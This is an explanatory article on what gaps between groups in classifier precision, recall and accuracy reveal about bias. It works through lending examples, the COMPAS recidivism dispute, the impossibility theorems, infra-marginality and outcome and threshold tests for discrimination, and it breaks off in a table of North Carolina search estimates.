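# What differences in precision, recall and accuracy between groups show about classifier bias

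## What do precision, recall and accuracy measure when they are computed for each group?

A classifier is a rule, now usually a statistical or machine-learning model, that sorts cases into classes. Many of the classifiers that matter most to people have only two classes. For example, a bank's model approves or refuses a loan application, and an employer's software passes a CV on or rejects it. All such models make mistakes, which may affect some people more than others. Auditors therefore often group the people a classifier has sorted by a protected category, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids or limits unequal treatment. They then work out how often the classifier was right in each group, usually by measuring precision, recall and accuracy. A difference between two groups on any such measure is called a performance gap.

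A performance gap between groups can be good evidence that a classifier is biased, but it isn't proof, because a gap can also arise when nobody has treated anyone unfairly. Telling these cases apart starts with knowing what each measure counts, since "right" means something different for precision, recall and accuracy.

### The confusion matrix

Suppose that a lender uses a classifier on 1,000 applicants from group A. Of these, 800 would repay a loan and 200 would not. The classifier approves 720 of the 800 and 60 of the 200. (The example assumes that the auditor knows how refused applicants would have behaved, which no real lender does.) Every applicant then falls into one of four boxes:

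| Group A | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 720 true positives (TP) | 60 false positives (FP) | 780 |
| Refused | 80 false negatives (FN) | 140 true negatives (TN) | 220 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

This two-by-two count is the confusion matrix. The second word of each label gives the classifier's decision, where "positive" means approval, and the first word shows whether that decision was correct. A false negative is therefore the refusal of an applicant who would have repaid. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains that the row totals count decisions, whether or not they were correct, while the column totals count real outcomes, whatever the model decided. Most misunderstandings of the measures come from mixing up rows and columns.

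All the basic measures are fractions built from the four boxes.

| Measure | What it is a share of | Formula | Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | all applicants | (TP + FN) / all | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Selection rate | all applicants | (TP + FP) / all | 780 / 1,000 = 78% |
| Recall | those who would repay | TP / (TP + FN) | 720 / 800 = 90% |
| False-negative rate | those who would repay | FN / (TP + FN) | 80 / 800 = 10% |
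| False-positive rate | those who would not repay | FP / (FP + TN) | 60 / 200 = 30% |
| Precision | those approved | TP / (TP + FP) | 720 / 780 = 92.3% |
| Accuracy | all applicants | (TP + TN) / all | 860 / 1,000 = 86% |

Recall is also called the true-positive rate or sensitivity, and precision is also called the positive predictive value. Recall and the false-negative rate add up to 100%, so the gap between two groups is the same size in both. The base rate is a property of the applicants and doesn't depend on the lender's classifier. The selection rate is calculated from the decisions alone, whether or not they were correct.

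Group B is smaller, with 100 applicants who would repay and 100 who would not. The classifier approves 90 of the first group and 30 of the second, which gives 90 true positives, 10 false negatives, 30 false positives and 70 true negatives.

### Whose complaint each measure answers

An applicant in group A who would have repaid but was turned down would naturally compare herself with others who would repay. The false-negative rate measures how often the lender refuses such applicants, because its denominator includes only the 800 who are creditworthy. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020), a review of fairness definitions, places measures of this kind closest to the viewpoint of the people a model judges, since they compare people with the same actual outcome. Equal opportunity is the criterion that recall, and therefore the false-negative rate,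 should be the same in every group.

Precision is the share of the 780 approved applicants who repay. Mitchell and colleagues associate it with the decision-maker, who knows only the model's prediction at the time of the decision. Precision also matters to the approved applicants, because a loan that someone cannot repay may damage that person's credit record. When a group's precision is lower, a larger share of its approved applicants face that risk. An outcome test for discrimination in effect compares precision between groups.

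Accuracy is the share of all applicants who are classified correctly, so it gives every mistake the same weight. It suits a lender who only wants to know how many decisions were wrong, but most lenders also care which kind of mistake was made, and so do applicants. Group A's 140 mistakes consist of 80 wrongful refusals and 60 bad loans, and its accuracy is 86%. A stricter classifier that made no bad loans but refused 140 good applicants would also have an accuracy of 86%, with precision at 100% and recall down to 82.5%. So would a laxer one that refused no good applicants and made 140 bad loans. The three classifiers have the same accuracy even though they treat the applicants who would repay very differently.

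Accuracy can also be high when a classifier gives every case the same label. If 90% of the messages in an inbox are spam, a filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate but lets no genuine email through. This example comes from *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Likewise, a lender who approved everyone in group A would be right 80% of the time, only six points less often than with the classifier. The ICO advises looking at precision and recall as well, and asking how each kind of error affects people. In a CV filter, false positives lead to wasted interviews, while false negatives deny qualified candidates a chance at the job.

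The same point holds outside lending and hiring. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Framing the AI Fairness Question?* considers a university whose model predicts which students will graduate. A student who drops out after a favourable prediction lowers the university's graduation rate, so the university has its own reason to care about precision. Recall falls when the model fails to identify students who would have graduated.

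Even specialists sometimes get the denominators wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false-positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait, divided by everyone predicted to have it. That fraction is the false discovery rate, which equals one minus precision. In group A, the false discovery rate is 60 out of 780, or 7.7%, whereas the false-positive rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%. The preprint by Mitchell and colleagues mixes up its examples, using people who got loans to illustrate a measure about refusals and people who did not get loans to illustrate a measure about approvals. When an audit reports an "error rate" for each group, the first thing to find out is therefore what the auditors divided by.

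### Which class counts as positive

Throughout, "positive" means the favourable class, such as applicants who would repay a loan or do a job well. Many models use the opposite labels. For example, a bank's model may be built to predict default, which makes default the positive class. In group A, the 80 good applicants whom the lender refused would then count as false positives and the 60 bad loans as false negatives, although the lender's decisions would be the same. Google's *AI Outside In* says that even many professionals find the terms confusing, partly because a "positive" classification may not identify a desirable trait. Mitchell and colleagues use both conventions in one paper, coding repayment as 1 in lending and re-arrest as 1 in pretrial detention decisions.

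Criminal justice is where the reversal causes most trouble, because the case that set off much of the research on fairness in algorithms comes from there. COMPAS is a commercial tool, in use in many US courts, that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and compared them with what defendants did over the following two years, taking a new arrest as the sign of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats reoffending as positive. Translating its figures means treating "will not reoffend" as positive instead:

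| What the figure counts | ProPublica's term | Term when "positive" is favourable | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | false-positive rate | false-negative rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | false-negative rate | false-positive rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | precision | negative predictive value | 63% | 59% |
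| Of those rated low risk, share who did not reoffend | negative predictive value | precision | 65% | 71% |

Switching which class counts as positive swaps the names of the false positive and false negative rates. It also changes precision, which is then calculated over a different set of people. Precision was four points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants when reoffending was the positive class, but six points lower when the favourable class was positive. Both figures are correct, so a reader who saw only "the precision gap" would not know which group it favoured. Only accuracy stays the same, because the switch does not change which decisions are correct. ProPublica's counts give an accuracy of about 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants under either convention.

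### Scores, cut-offs and calibration

Most classifiers give each person a score, and the decision-maker picks a cut-off at which the answer becomes yes. A lender might score applicants from 0 to 1 and approve everyone at 0.7 or more. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 means fewer approvals, so recall and the false-positive rate fall or stay the same, while precision usually rises. Each confusion matrix therefore describes the results at one cut-off, and a gap between groups can grow or shrink when the cut-off moves, even though no score has changed. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest risk. When ProPublica counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk rating. When it counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to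 get a false high-risk rating.

Calibration is a property of the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off. Scores are calibrated across groups when people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. Suppose 100 applicants in group A and 20 in group B score 0.7. If about 70 in group A and 14 in group B would repay, a score of 0.7 means the same thing in both groups. Many writers also require the chance to equal the score, as it does here. Because calibration concerns sets of people, the defaults of the other 30 or so applicants in group A do not show that the score was wrong. Like precision, calibration measures how often the outcome occurs among people who received a given prediction, but it compares people score by score, while precision pools everyone above the cut-off.

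### Three meanings of "bias"

A fair amount of the disagreement about biased classifiers comes from the word "bias". Danks and London (2017) complained that debates were suffering because some people used it as a description and others as an accusation. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, they propose using the word neutrally, to mean deviation from a standard, and then specifying whether the standard is statistical, moral or legal. A recent encyclopedia entry, *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026), still includes prejudiced, unjust, inaccurate and merely "disparate" performance in a single definition.

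One common meaning of "bias" is a performance gap. If recall is 90% for men and 80% for women, people will call the classifier biased against women, which is harmless as a description of the figures. But Mitchell and colleagues observe that in popular use the word also implies that the difference is unjustified. The confusion matrix shows only the difference, so calling it unjustified requires a separate argument.

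Statisticians use the word "bias" differently. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, describes statistical bias as systematic distortion, as opposed to random error, which balances out on average. A model can have this kind of bias, for instance if it underestimates every group B applicant's chance of repaying by ten percentage points. The data used to audit the model can also be distorted. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrant communities that borrowed and repaid through informal lenders. Records that cover only formal banks make members of these communities look like worse borrowers than they are, so an auditor who relies on those records will misjudge the model. Separately, a gap between groups may be due to random error if it is based on only a few people.

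Wrongful discrimination is a moral or legal judgment about how someone treated people, and it can be present even in data without statistical bias. Mitchell and colleagues imagine data built on a perfect measure of crime. The data would contain no statistical bias, yet the crime rates could still reflect social injustice, including in how the law defines a crime. A disadvantage can also exist without being unlawful. In the ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, a bank discovers that its credit model tends to give women lower scores. The regulator writes that this looks discriminatory but may still be lawful if using the system is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

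European law partly settles when a gap between groups is evidence of wrongful discrimination, though it does so for gaps in how often groups receive a given outcome rather than gaps in performance. According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026), such a gap does not by itself amount to discrimination, but it may be enough for a court to presume discrimination. The organisation must then prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment.

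## Why can one classifier look fair on one measure and unfair on another?

The lender's classifier approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not, whether they belong to group A or group B. An auditor who compared only recall would find no performance gap. Precision and accuracy, however, are both lower in group B:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | 100 / 200 = 50% |
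| Recall | 720 / 800 = 90% | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | 60 / 200 = 30% | 30 / 100 = 30% |
| Precision | 720 / 780 = 92.3% | 90 / 120 = 75% |
| Accuracy | 860 / 1,000 = 86% | 160 / 200 = 80% |

The difference in base rates produces both gaps. Suppose that 160 of the 200 applicants in group B would repay, which is 80%, as in group A. With the same error rates, the lender would approve 144 of those 160 and 12 of the other 40. Precision would then be 144 out of 156, or 92.3%, and accuracy would be 172 out of 200, or 86%, so both gaps would disappear.

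### How the base rate enters accuracy

Accuracy is a weighted average of how often the classifier is right about good payers and how often it is right about bad payers. Writing p for the base rate, TPR for recall and FPR for the false-positive rate:

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

For group A this gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, and for group B it gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80. When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one line from the other leaves:

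accuracy gap = (difference in base rates) × (TPR + FPR − 1)

The accuracy gap of six points is the difference between the groups' shares of good payers (0.3) multiplied by the difference between the classifier's success with good payers (90%) and with bad payers (70%). Because this classifier is better at recognising good payers, it is more accurate in group A, which has more of them. A stricter classifier, with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups, would have an accuracy of 74% in group A and 80% in group B, so the gap would favour group B even though the two groups' error rates were still equal.

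Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, calls the leftover gap a "base-rate floor". The gap vanishes when the base rates are equal or when TPR and FPR add up to one, and *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) identifies the same two exceptions. A classifier whose rates add up to one can be better than random, though Naidu mistakenly describes it as no better. For example, a classifier that approves 80% of good payers and 20% of bad ones meets this condition and is right 80% of the time in any group.

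A random classifier approves good and bad payers equally often, but its accuracy can differ considerably between groups. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose model preselects 30% of mortgage applicants at random. A third of the experienced workers would repay, but only a tenth of the young workers. The selection rate, recall and false-positive rate are 30% in both groups. Accuracy is 57% for experienced workers and 66% for young workers, because the model rejects most applicants and more of the young workers would default. Precision is higher for experienced workers, at 33% against 10%.

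Equal accuracy is no more reassuring, since it can hide opposite errors. Suppose the lender also has a group C, with the same size and base rate as group B:

| | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers refused | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Bad payers approved | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | 75% | 87.5% |

The lender makes 40 mistakes in each group, but it refuses creditworthy applicants three times as often in group C.

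### How the base rate enters precision

The approved applicants are a mixture of good and bad payers, and the mixture depends on how many of each applied. As a share of the whole group, the approved good payers are p × TPR and the approved bad payers are (1 − p) × FPR. Dividing one by the other gives the number of good loans for every bad one:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

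Group A's applicants include four good payers for every bad one, while group B's include one good payer for every bad one. In both groups, the classifier approves good payers at three times the rate of bad ones. In group A, the lender therefore makes twelve good loans for every bad one, so precision is 12/13, or 92.3%. In group B, it makes three good loans for every bad one, so precision is 75%.

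Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, arranges the same relationship to give the false-positive rate. With PPV for precision and FNR for the false-negative rate, the identity is:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Once three of these quantities are fixed, the fourth follows. Suppose a regulator wanted group B to have the same precision as group A, with recall staying at 90%. The false-positive rate in group B would have to be 1 × 1/12 × 0.9, or 7.5%. The lender could then approve only seven or eight of the 100 bad payers in group B, instead of 30, while still approving 30% of the bad payers in group A. Nor could the lender lower group A's precision to 75% instead, because at a recall of 90% that would require a false-positive rate of 120%. Even if the lender approved everyone in group A, precision would be 80%.

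Recall and precision can both be equal across groups when base rates differ, but only if the false-positive rates are unequal. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) warns that the difference between those rates may have to be large. Equalising both recall and precision may also be unachievable in practice. A lender with no better information about group B would normally have to raise the cut-off to make fewer bad loans, and would then also refuse more of the group's good payers.

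### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute of this kind is about COMPAS, the risk score for criminal defendants, where "positive" usually means high risk. The error that harms a defendant is therefore the false positive, which is equivalent to a false negative in lending. The court sees someone who would not reoffend as dangerous and may jail them before trial.

ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. It argued that COMPAS was biased mainly because, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a higher-risk rating, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, responded by comparing predictive values. Among defendants rated higher-risk, similar shares of each group went on to reoffend (63% of Black and 59% of white defendants in ProPublica's own figures). Flores, Bechtel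 and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. They preferred to test for calibration, and found that COMPAS passed.

Chouldechova's identity explains how both sides' figures could be correct. In ProPublica's data, police rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants. The data counted rearrest as reoffending, though it may not be a fair measure. With base rates that far apart and precision about equal, the false-positive and false-negative rates could not both be equal. Chouldechova found the same pattern across the range of cut-offs at which COMPAS had roughly equal precision, so a different definition of "high risk" would not have settled the argument.

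The identity does not determine the exact gaps that ProPublica found. For all defendants together, COMPAS had a precision of 61% and rated 63% of reoffenders as higher risk. If both figures had held within each group, it would have wrongly rated about 42% of Black non-reoffenders and 26% of white ones as higher risk. The real gap was wider, partly because COMPAS rated 72% of Black reoffenders as higher risk but only 52% of white ones. The base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but they did not determine how much of it would fall on people who did not reoffend.

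Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring the base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denied this, saying that the analysis had accounted for the difference in reoffending. The original analysis did include a regression that adjusted for criminal history, age, sex and later reoffending, and ProPublica reported that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. This answer is weaker than it appears because the regression, like an error rate, compares people according to what they later did. Two groups of non-reoffenders can still differ in how likely they were to reoffend, and a calibrated score will reflect that difference unless the other variables capture it fully.

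A better reply was that the two sides were judging the score from different positions. ProPublica quoted the view that the score might be unbiased for the person passing sentence but biased for the defendant. Chouldechova shows that if every high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a penalty, the average extra penalty for Black non-reoffenders, compared with white non-reoffenders, is that amount multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an addition of 12 months, the difference is about two and a half months, and the fact that a gap is mathematically unavoidable does not reduce it.

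A flaw in ProPublica's data later provided an accidental test of the formulas. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that the journalists had dropped recently scored defendants who had not reoffended, because two years had not yet passed, but had kept those who had. This left 998 reoffenders too many in the data. Removing them lowered both base rates:

| | Black defendants, original | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, original | White defendants, corrected |
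|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Of non-reoffenders, share rated higher risk | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Of reoffenders, share rated low risk | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 62.4% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

The correction hardly changed the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held. Precision fell by eight percentage points for Black defendants and ten for white defendants, although no one's score had changed. The accuracy gap grew from about three points to more than six, because the correction gave more weight to non-reoffenders, and COMPAS correctly classified 77% of white non-reoffenders but only 55% of Black ones.

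### The impossibility theorems

Chouldechova's result concerns a classifier with a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions, which in the lending example are:

- Calibration within groups, in the stricter sense that the chance of repayment equals the score.
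- Balance for the positive class: the average score of good payers is the same in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: the average score of bad payers is the same in both groups.

The theorem states that all three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The reason is short enough to set out here. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. That average is also made up of the good payers' average score, x, and the bad payers' average score, y, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × y. Solving for y gives:

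y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x)

If good payers average 0.9 in both groups, bad payers must average 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 in group A and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 in group B, which violates balance for the negative class. Two groups with different base rates can have the same average score for good payers and the same average score for bad payers only if every good payer scores 1 and every bad payer scores 0.

When groups have equal base rates, a lender can always meet all three conditions by giving every applicant the base rate as a score, but that score is useless for deciding whom to approve. More informative scores may or may not meet the conditions.

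Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the scorer already knows the true chance of the outcome for every combination of recorded characteristics, so more data would remove the conflict only if it made prediction perfect. Replacing the model with a loan officer would not remove it either, because the proof applies to scores from any source. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

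This last point is useful to auditors because small differences in base rates force only small conflicts between fairness measures. If group B's base rate were 78% instead of 50%, equal error rates would give it a precision of 91.4%, less than a point below group A's. An auditor who found a 17-point gap in precision between groups with such similar base rates would need another explanation.

Smola and Smola (2026) write in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers on educational and employment tests had run into such conflicts by the 1970s. Their paper includes a general version for three families of criteria: equal score distributions overall, equal score distributions among people with the same outcome, and equal chances of the outcome among people with the same score. When base rates differ between groups, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of them.

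Smola and Smola also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair if the groups' data differ at all, because the model will always violate some further criterion. This result is less damaging than it sounds because their proof lets a criterion require almost any function of people's data to have the same average in each group. For many such functions, nobody would have reason to complain about a difference.

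### How to read a gap in each measure

The formula for recall does not include the base rate. If more applicants from group B were bad payers, but the lender treated the group's good payers as before, recall would stay at 90%. A recall gap means that the classifier refuses qualified people more often in one group. Unequal base rates alone cannot explain such a gap, but differences in how risk is spread within the groups can, even with a single cut-off. Any audit should report the false-positive rate alongside recall, since a lender can reach 100% recall by approving everyone.

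Precision should be interpreted alongside the base rate. Dividing the ratio of good to bad loans by the ratio of good to bad applicants shows how much the classifier improved on the applicant pool. The result is 3 in both groups (12/4 in group A and 3/1 in group B), so the difference in base rates accounts for the whole precision gap. Equal precision should be checked the same way. In ProPublica's tables, a higher-risk COMPAS rating multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.61 for Black defendants and by 2.23 for white defendants. Precision was similar in the two groups partly because the higher base rate among Black defendants made up for a less informative rating.

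For accuracy, the auditor can recalculate both groups' figures at a common base rate. If the groups have the same false positive and false negative rates, the gap disappears. If they don't, the size of the gap depends on the base rate chosen, and so can which group has the higher accuracy. With the error rates that ProPublica measured, COMPAS would be right about 60% of Black and 69% of white defendants if 30% of each group reoffended, but about 67% of Black and 60% of white defendants if 70% did. When the result reverses like this, the accuracy gap depends mostly on the base rate, and the auditor should report the two error rates for each group instead.

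## Can a gap appear when every group faces the same cut-off?

A gap can appear under a single cut-off even when every score is exactly right. Suppose that a second lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying and approves everyone whose chance is at least 70%. Group A has 200 applicants, 100 with a 95% chance of repaying and 100 with a 40% chance. Group B also has 200, 100 with a 75% chance and 100 with a 40% chance. The lender approves the stronger half of each group and refuses the weaker half. If people repay at exactly the rates that their probabilities imply, the results are:

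| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 95 | 75 |
| Approved, would not repay | 5 | 25 |
| Refused, would repay | 40 | 40 |
| Refused, would not repay | 60 | 60 |
| Base rate | 135 / 200 = 67.5% | 115 / 200 = 57.5% |
| Precision | 95 / 100 = 95% | 75 / 100 = 75% |
| Recall | 95 / 135 = 70% | 75 / 115 = 65% |
| Accuracy | 155 / 200 = 77.5% | 135 / 200 = 67.5% |

Precision is 20 points lower for group B, recall is 5 points lower and accuracy is 10 points lower. Yet the lender treated nobody differently because of their group. It would have approved a member of group A with a 75% chance of repaying, and it refused everyone with a 40% chance.

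Equalising the two groups' base rates would not close the gaps. If the weaker half of group B had a 60% chance of repaying instead of 40%, the group's base rate would be 67.5%, the same as group A's, and the lender would make the same decisions. Precision in group B would still be 75%, but recall would fall to 75 out of 135, or 56%, and accuracy to 57.5%. Both would fall because the lender would refuse more people who would have repaid, all of them fairly close to the cut-off.

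### Risk distributions

A group's risk distribution describes how the true probabilities of the outcome are spread across its members. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that a risk distribution and a cut-off together determine nearly every measure that auditors use. The base rate is the mean of the whole distribution. The selection rate is the share of the group at or above the cut-off, and precision is the mean probability among those people. Writing R for a person's probability and t for the cut-off:

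precision = average of R among people with R ≥ t

recall = selection rate × precision / base rate

For group A, recall is 0.5 × 0.95 / 0.675, or 70%.

Two groups' repayment probabilities can differ in mean, spread or both. The spread depends partly on what the lender knows. If its records predict repayment well, most applicants will have probabilities near 0 or 1. If they predict it poorly, most will be close to the group's base rate. A probability can therefore be exactly right given the information used, even when the people who share it differ greatly.

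A lender can therefore still discriminate while applying one cut-off to calibrated scores. Suppose the 100 refused applicants in group B are 40 people with an 85% chance of repaying and 60 with a 10% chance. Their average chance is 40%, so a lender that ignored whatever distinguishes them could score them all at 40% and refuse them all. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that does this by judging applicants only on their postcode, and compare it to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. A single cut-off is a good defence only if the lender has used the relevant information it had.

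### The margin and the average

Economists who study discrimination often use the word to mean a double standard, such as requiring a higher chance of repayment from one group than from another. The idea comes from Gary Becker, who called it taste-based discrimination. His definition also covered decision-makers who were not prejudiced but did not know how good the people they turned away were.

A double standard is a difference in cut-offs, so it affects people near the cut-off, whom economists call marginal. Precision is an average over everyone above the cut-off, including applicants whom the lender would have approved under almost any rule. Recall and the error rates also count people far from the margin. When risk distributions differ between groups, these averages do not reveal the cut-off, a problem called infra-marginality.

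In this example, nobody in group A has a probability between 40% and 95%, so the lender could raise that group's cut-off to 90%, or lower it to 45%, without changing any decisions. An auditor would see the same confusion matrix whether the lender was stricter with group A, more lenient, or even-handed. Real groups rarely have such a wide empty range, so moving the cut-off would normally change some decisions, but an auditor who sees only the totals still cannot tell where the cut-off is.

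Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that gaps in error rates reflect the shapes of risk distributions more than the quality of decisions. This is true of a lender like the one above, with accurate probabilities and one cut-off. The conclusion is less helpful to an auditor who does not yet know whether the probabilities are accurate, because a faulty model can produce the same gaps.

### Equal error rates from worse scores

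Because error rates depend on the shape of the distribution, they can become more equal when a model gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed this with ProPublica's COMPAS data from Broward County. They built their own model to predict arrests for violent offences and assumed that a court would detain every defendant with a risk above 25%. As in the COMPAS dispute, "positive" means reoffending, so the false-positive rate is the share of people who would not reoffend but are detained.

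They used a statistic called AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well the scores separated the two kinds of defendant. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. It is 0.5 for scores that carry no information and 1 for perfect scores, and it does not depend on any cut-off.

The model's AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so it ranked people about equally well in both groups, but its false-positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Police had rearrested about 21% of Black defendants for violent offences, compared with 12% of white defendants, and a larger share of Black defendants had a risk above 25%.

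Corbett-Davies and Goel then degraded the scores of Black defendants. They pooled low-risk and high-risk defendants and gave everyone in a pool its average risk, using larger and larger pools. The scores remained calibrated but moved towards the group's average. Because that average was below the 25% cut-off, fewer Black defendants scored above the cut-off as the pools grew, whether or not they would have reoffended. The two groups' false-positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. By then, chance would largely have determined which Black defendants the court detained.

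This result holds for one way of degrading scores and one cut-off. If the cut-off had been below the group's average, pooling would eventually have pushed people above the cut-off and raised the false-positive rate. The court could also have equalised the rates by using a different cut-off for each group, which has its own drawbacks. Still, the experiment shows that a group can have a higher error rate without the model having poorer information about it, contrary to a common assumption.

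An error rate can also improve because the mix of people in the data changes. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start pursuing minor drug offences, mostly against Black people, and that courts release these low-risk defendants before trial. Suppose a court had been detaining 30 of 100 Black defendants who would not reoffend. If prosecutors charge 50 more Black people who would not reoffend and the court releases them all, the false-positive rate falls from 30% to 20%, even though the same 30 people are still in jail and 50 others now face charges.

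### Becker's outcome test

Researchers who study human decisions usually cannot see the cut-off. They know which applicants a loan officer approved, but not how likely an applicant had to be to repay in order to be approved. The simplest way to look for a double standard is the benchmark test, which compares selection rates. A bank that approves a smaller share of applicants from one group may be discriminating, or a smaller share of that group's applicants may be creditworthy. Researchers rarely have enough information about the applicants to tell which explanation is right.

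Becker proposed the outcome test, which in lending compares precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, between groups. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) summarises the argument that even if fewer minority applicants are creditworthy, those the bank approves should repay as often as approved white applicants, unless the bank discriminates. If minority borrowers repay more often, the bank has probably been approving only exceptionally strong minority applicants.

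Which way the test reads depends on whether the decision helps or harms the person:

| Decision | Success rate | Sign of a double standard against a group |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a loan | Share of borrowers who repay | Higher than for other groups |
| Hiring an applicant | Share of those hired who do the job well | Higher than for other groups |
| Searching a driver | Share of searches that find contraband (the hit rate) | Lower than for other groups |

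The hit rate is precision with "carrying contraband" as the positive class, the reverse of the convention used for lending. A low hit rate for a group suggests that officers search its members on weaker evidence.

In lending, people who use the outcome test interpret a precision gap in the opposite direction from many auditors. If precision is 95% in group A and 75% in group B, someone who treats precision as a measure of quality would say the classifier serves group B badly, while someone using the outcome test would suspect that the lender is too strict with group A. In the example, both would be wrong about the cut-off, which is 70% for everyone.

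Simoiu and colleagues describe an attempt to defend the test using a model of police searches by the economists Knowles, Persico and Todd. In the model, drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of getting caught, and officers weigh the benefit of a find against the cost of a search. Once both sides have adjusted to each other, the hit rate equals the cut-off and infra-marginality disappears. The criminologists Engel and Tillyer objected that the model requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is.

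Without such assumptions, even search rates and hit rates together may mislead. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two hypothetical settings in which officers search 71% of drivers in a red group and 64% in a blue group, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. The figures that a researcher would see are identical, but the cut-offs are not:

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for searching red drivers | 30% | 30% |
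| Cut-off for searching blue drivers | 35% | 25% |
| Group facing discrimination | Red | Blue |

In both settings, officers search red drivers more often and those searches succeed less often, so the benchmark and outcome tests both indicate discrimination against red drivers. Both tests are wrong in the second setting, where officers need less evidence to search blue drivers. Searches of blue drivers still succeed more often there because blue drivers' risks are about twice as spread out as in the first setting, which makes it easier for officers to tell who is carrying something.

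Simoiu and colleagues argue that this pattern could easily arise in practice. For example, innocent members of a group that expects discrimination might act nervously around the police, which would make them harder to tell from the guilty.

### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues' solution was to estimate the cut-offs directly. Their threshold test assumes that each traffic stop follows three steps:

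1. The officer judges the probability that the driver is carrying contraband. For drivers of one race in one police department, these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with one parameter for its mean and one for its spread.
2. The officer searches the driver if the probability reaches the department's cut-off for that race.
3. The search finds contraband with the probability that the officer judged.

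Each race in each department has three unknowns (the mean, the spread and the cut-off) but only two observed figures, the search rate and the hit rate. With four racial groups and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. To make the problem solvable, the test assumes that each mean and each spread combines one effect for the driver's race with one for the department. This leaves only 206 numbers to describe all the risk distributions, plus 400 cut-offs. The test also pulls the estimates for departments with few stops towards the overall pattern.

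Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. Each interval in the last column has a 95% chance of containing the true cut-off if the model is right.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
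| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

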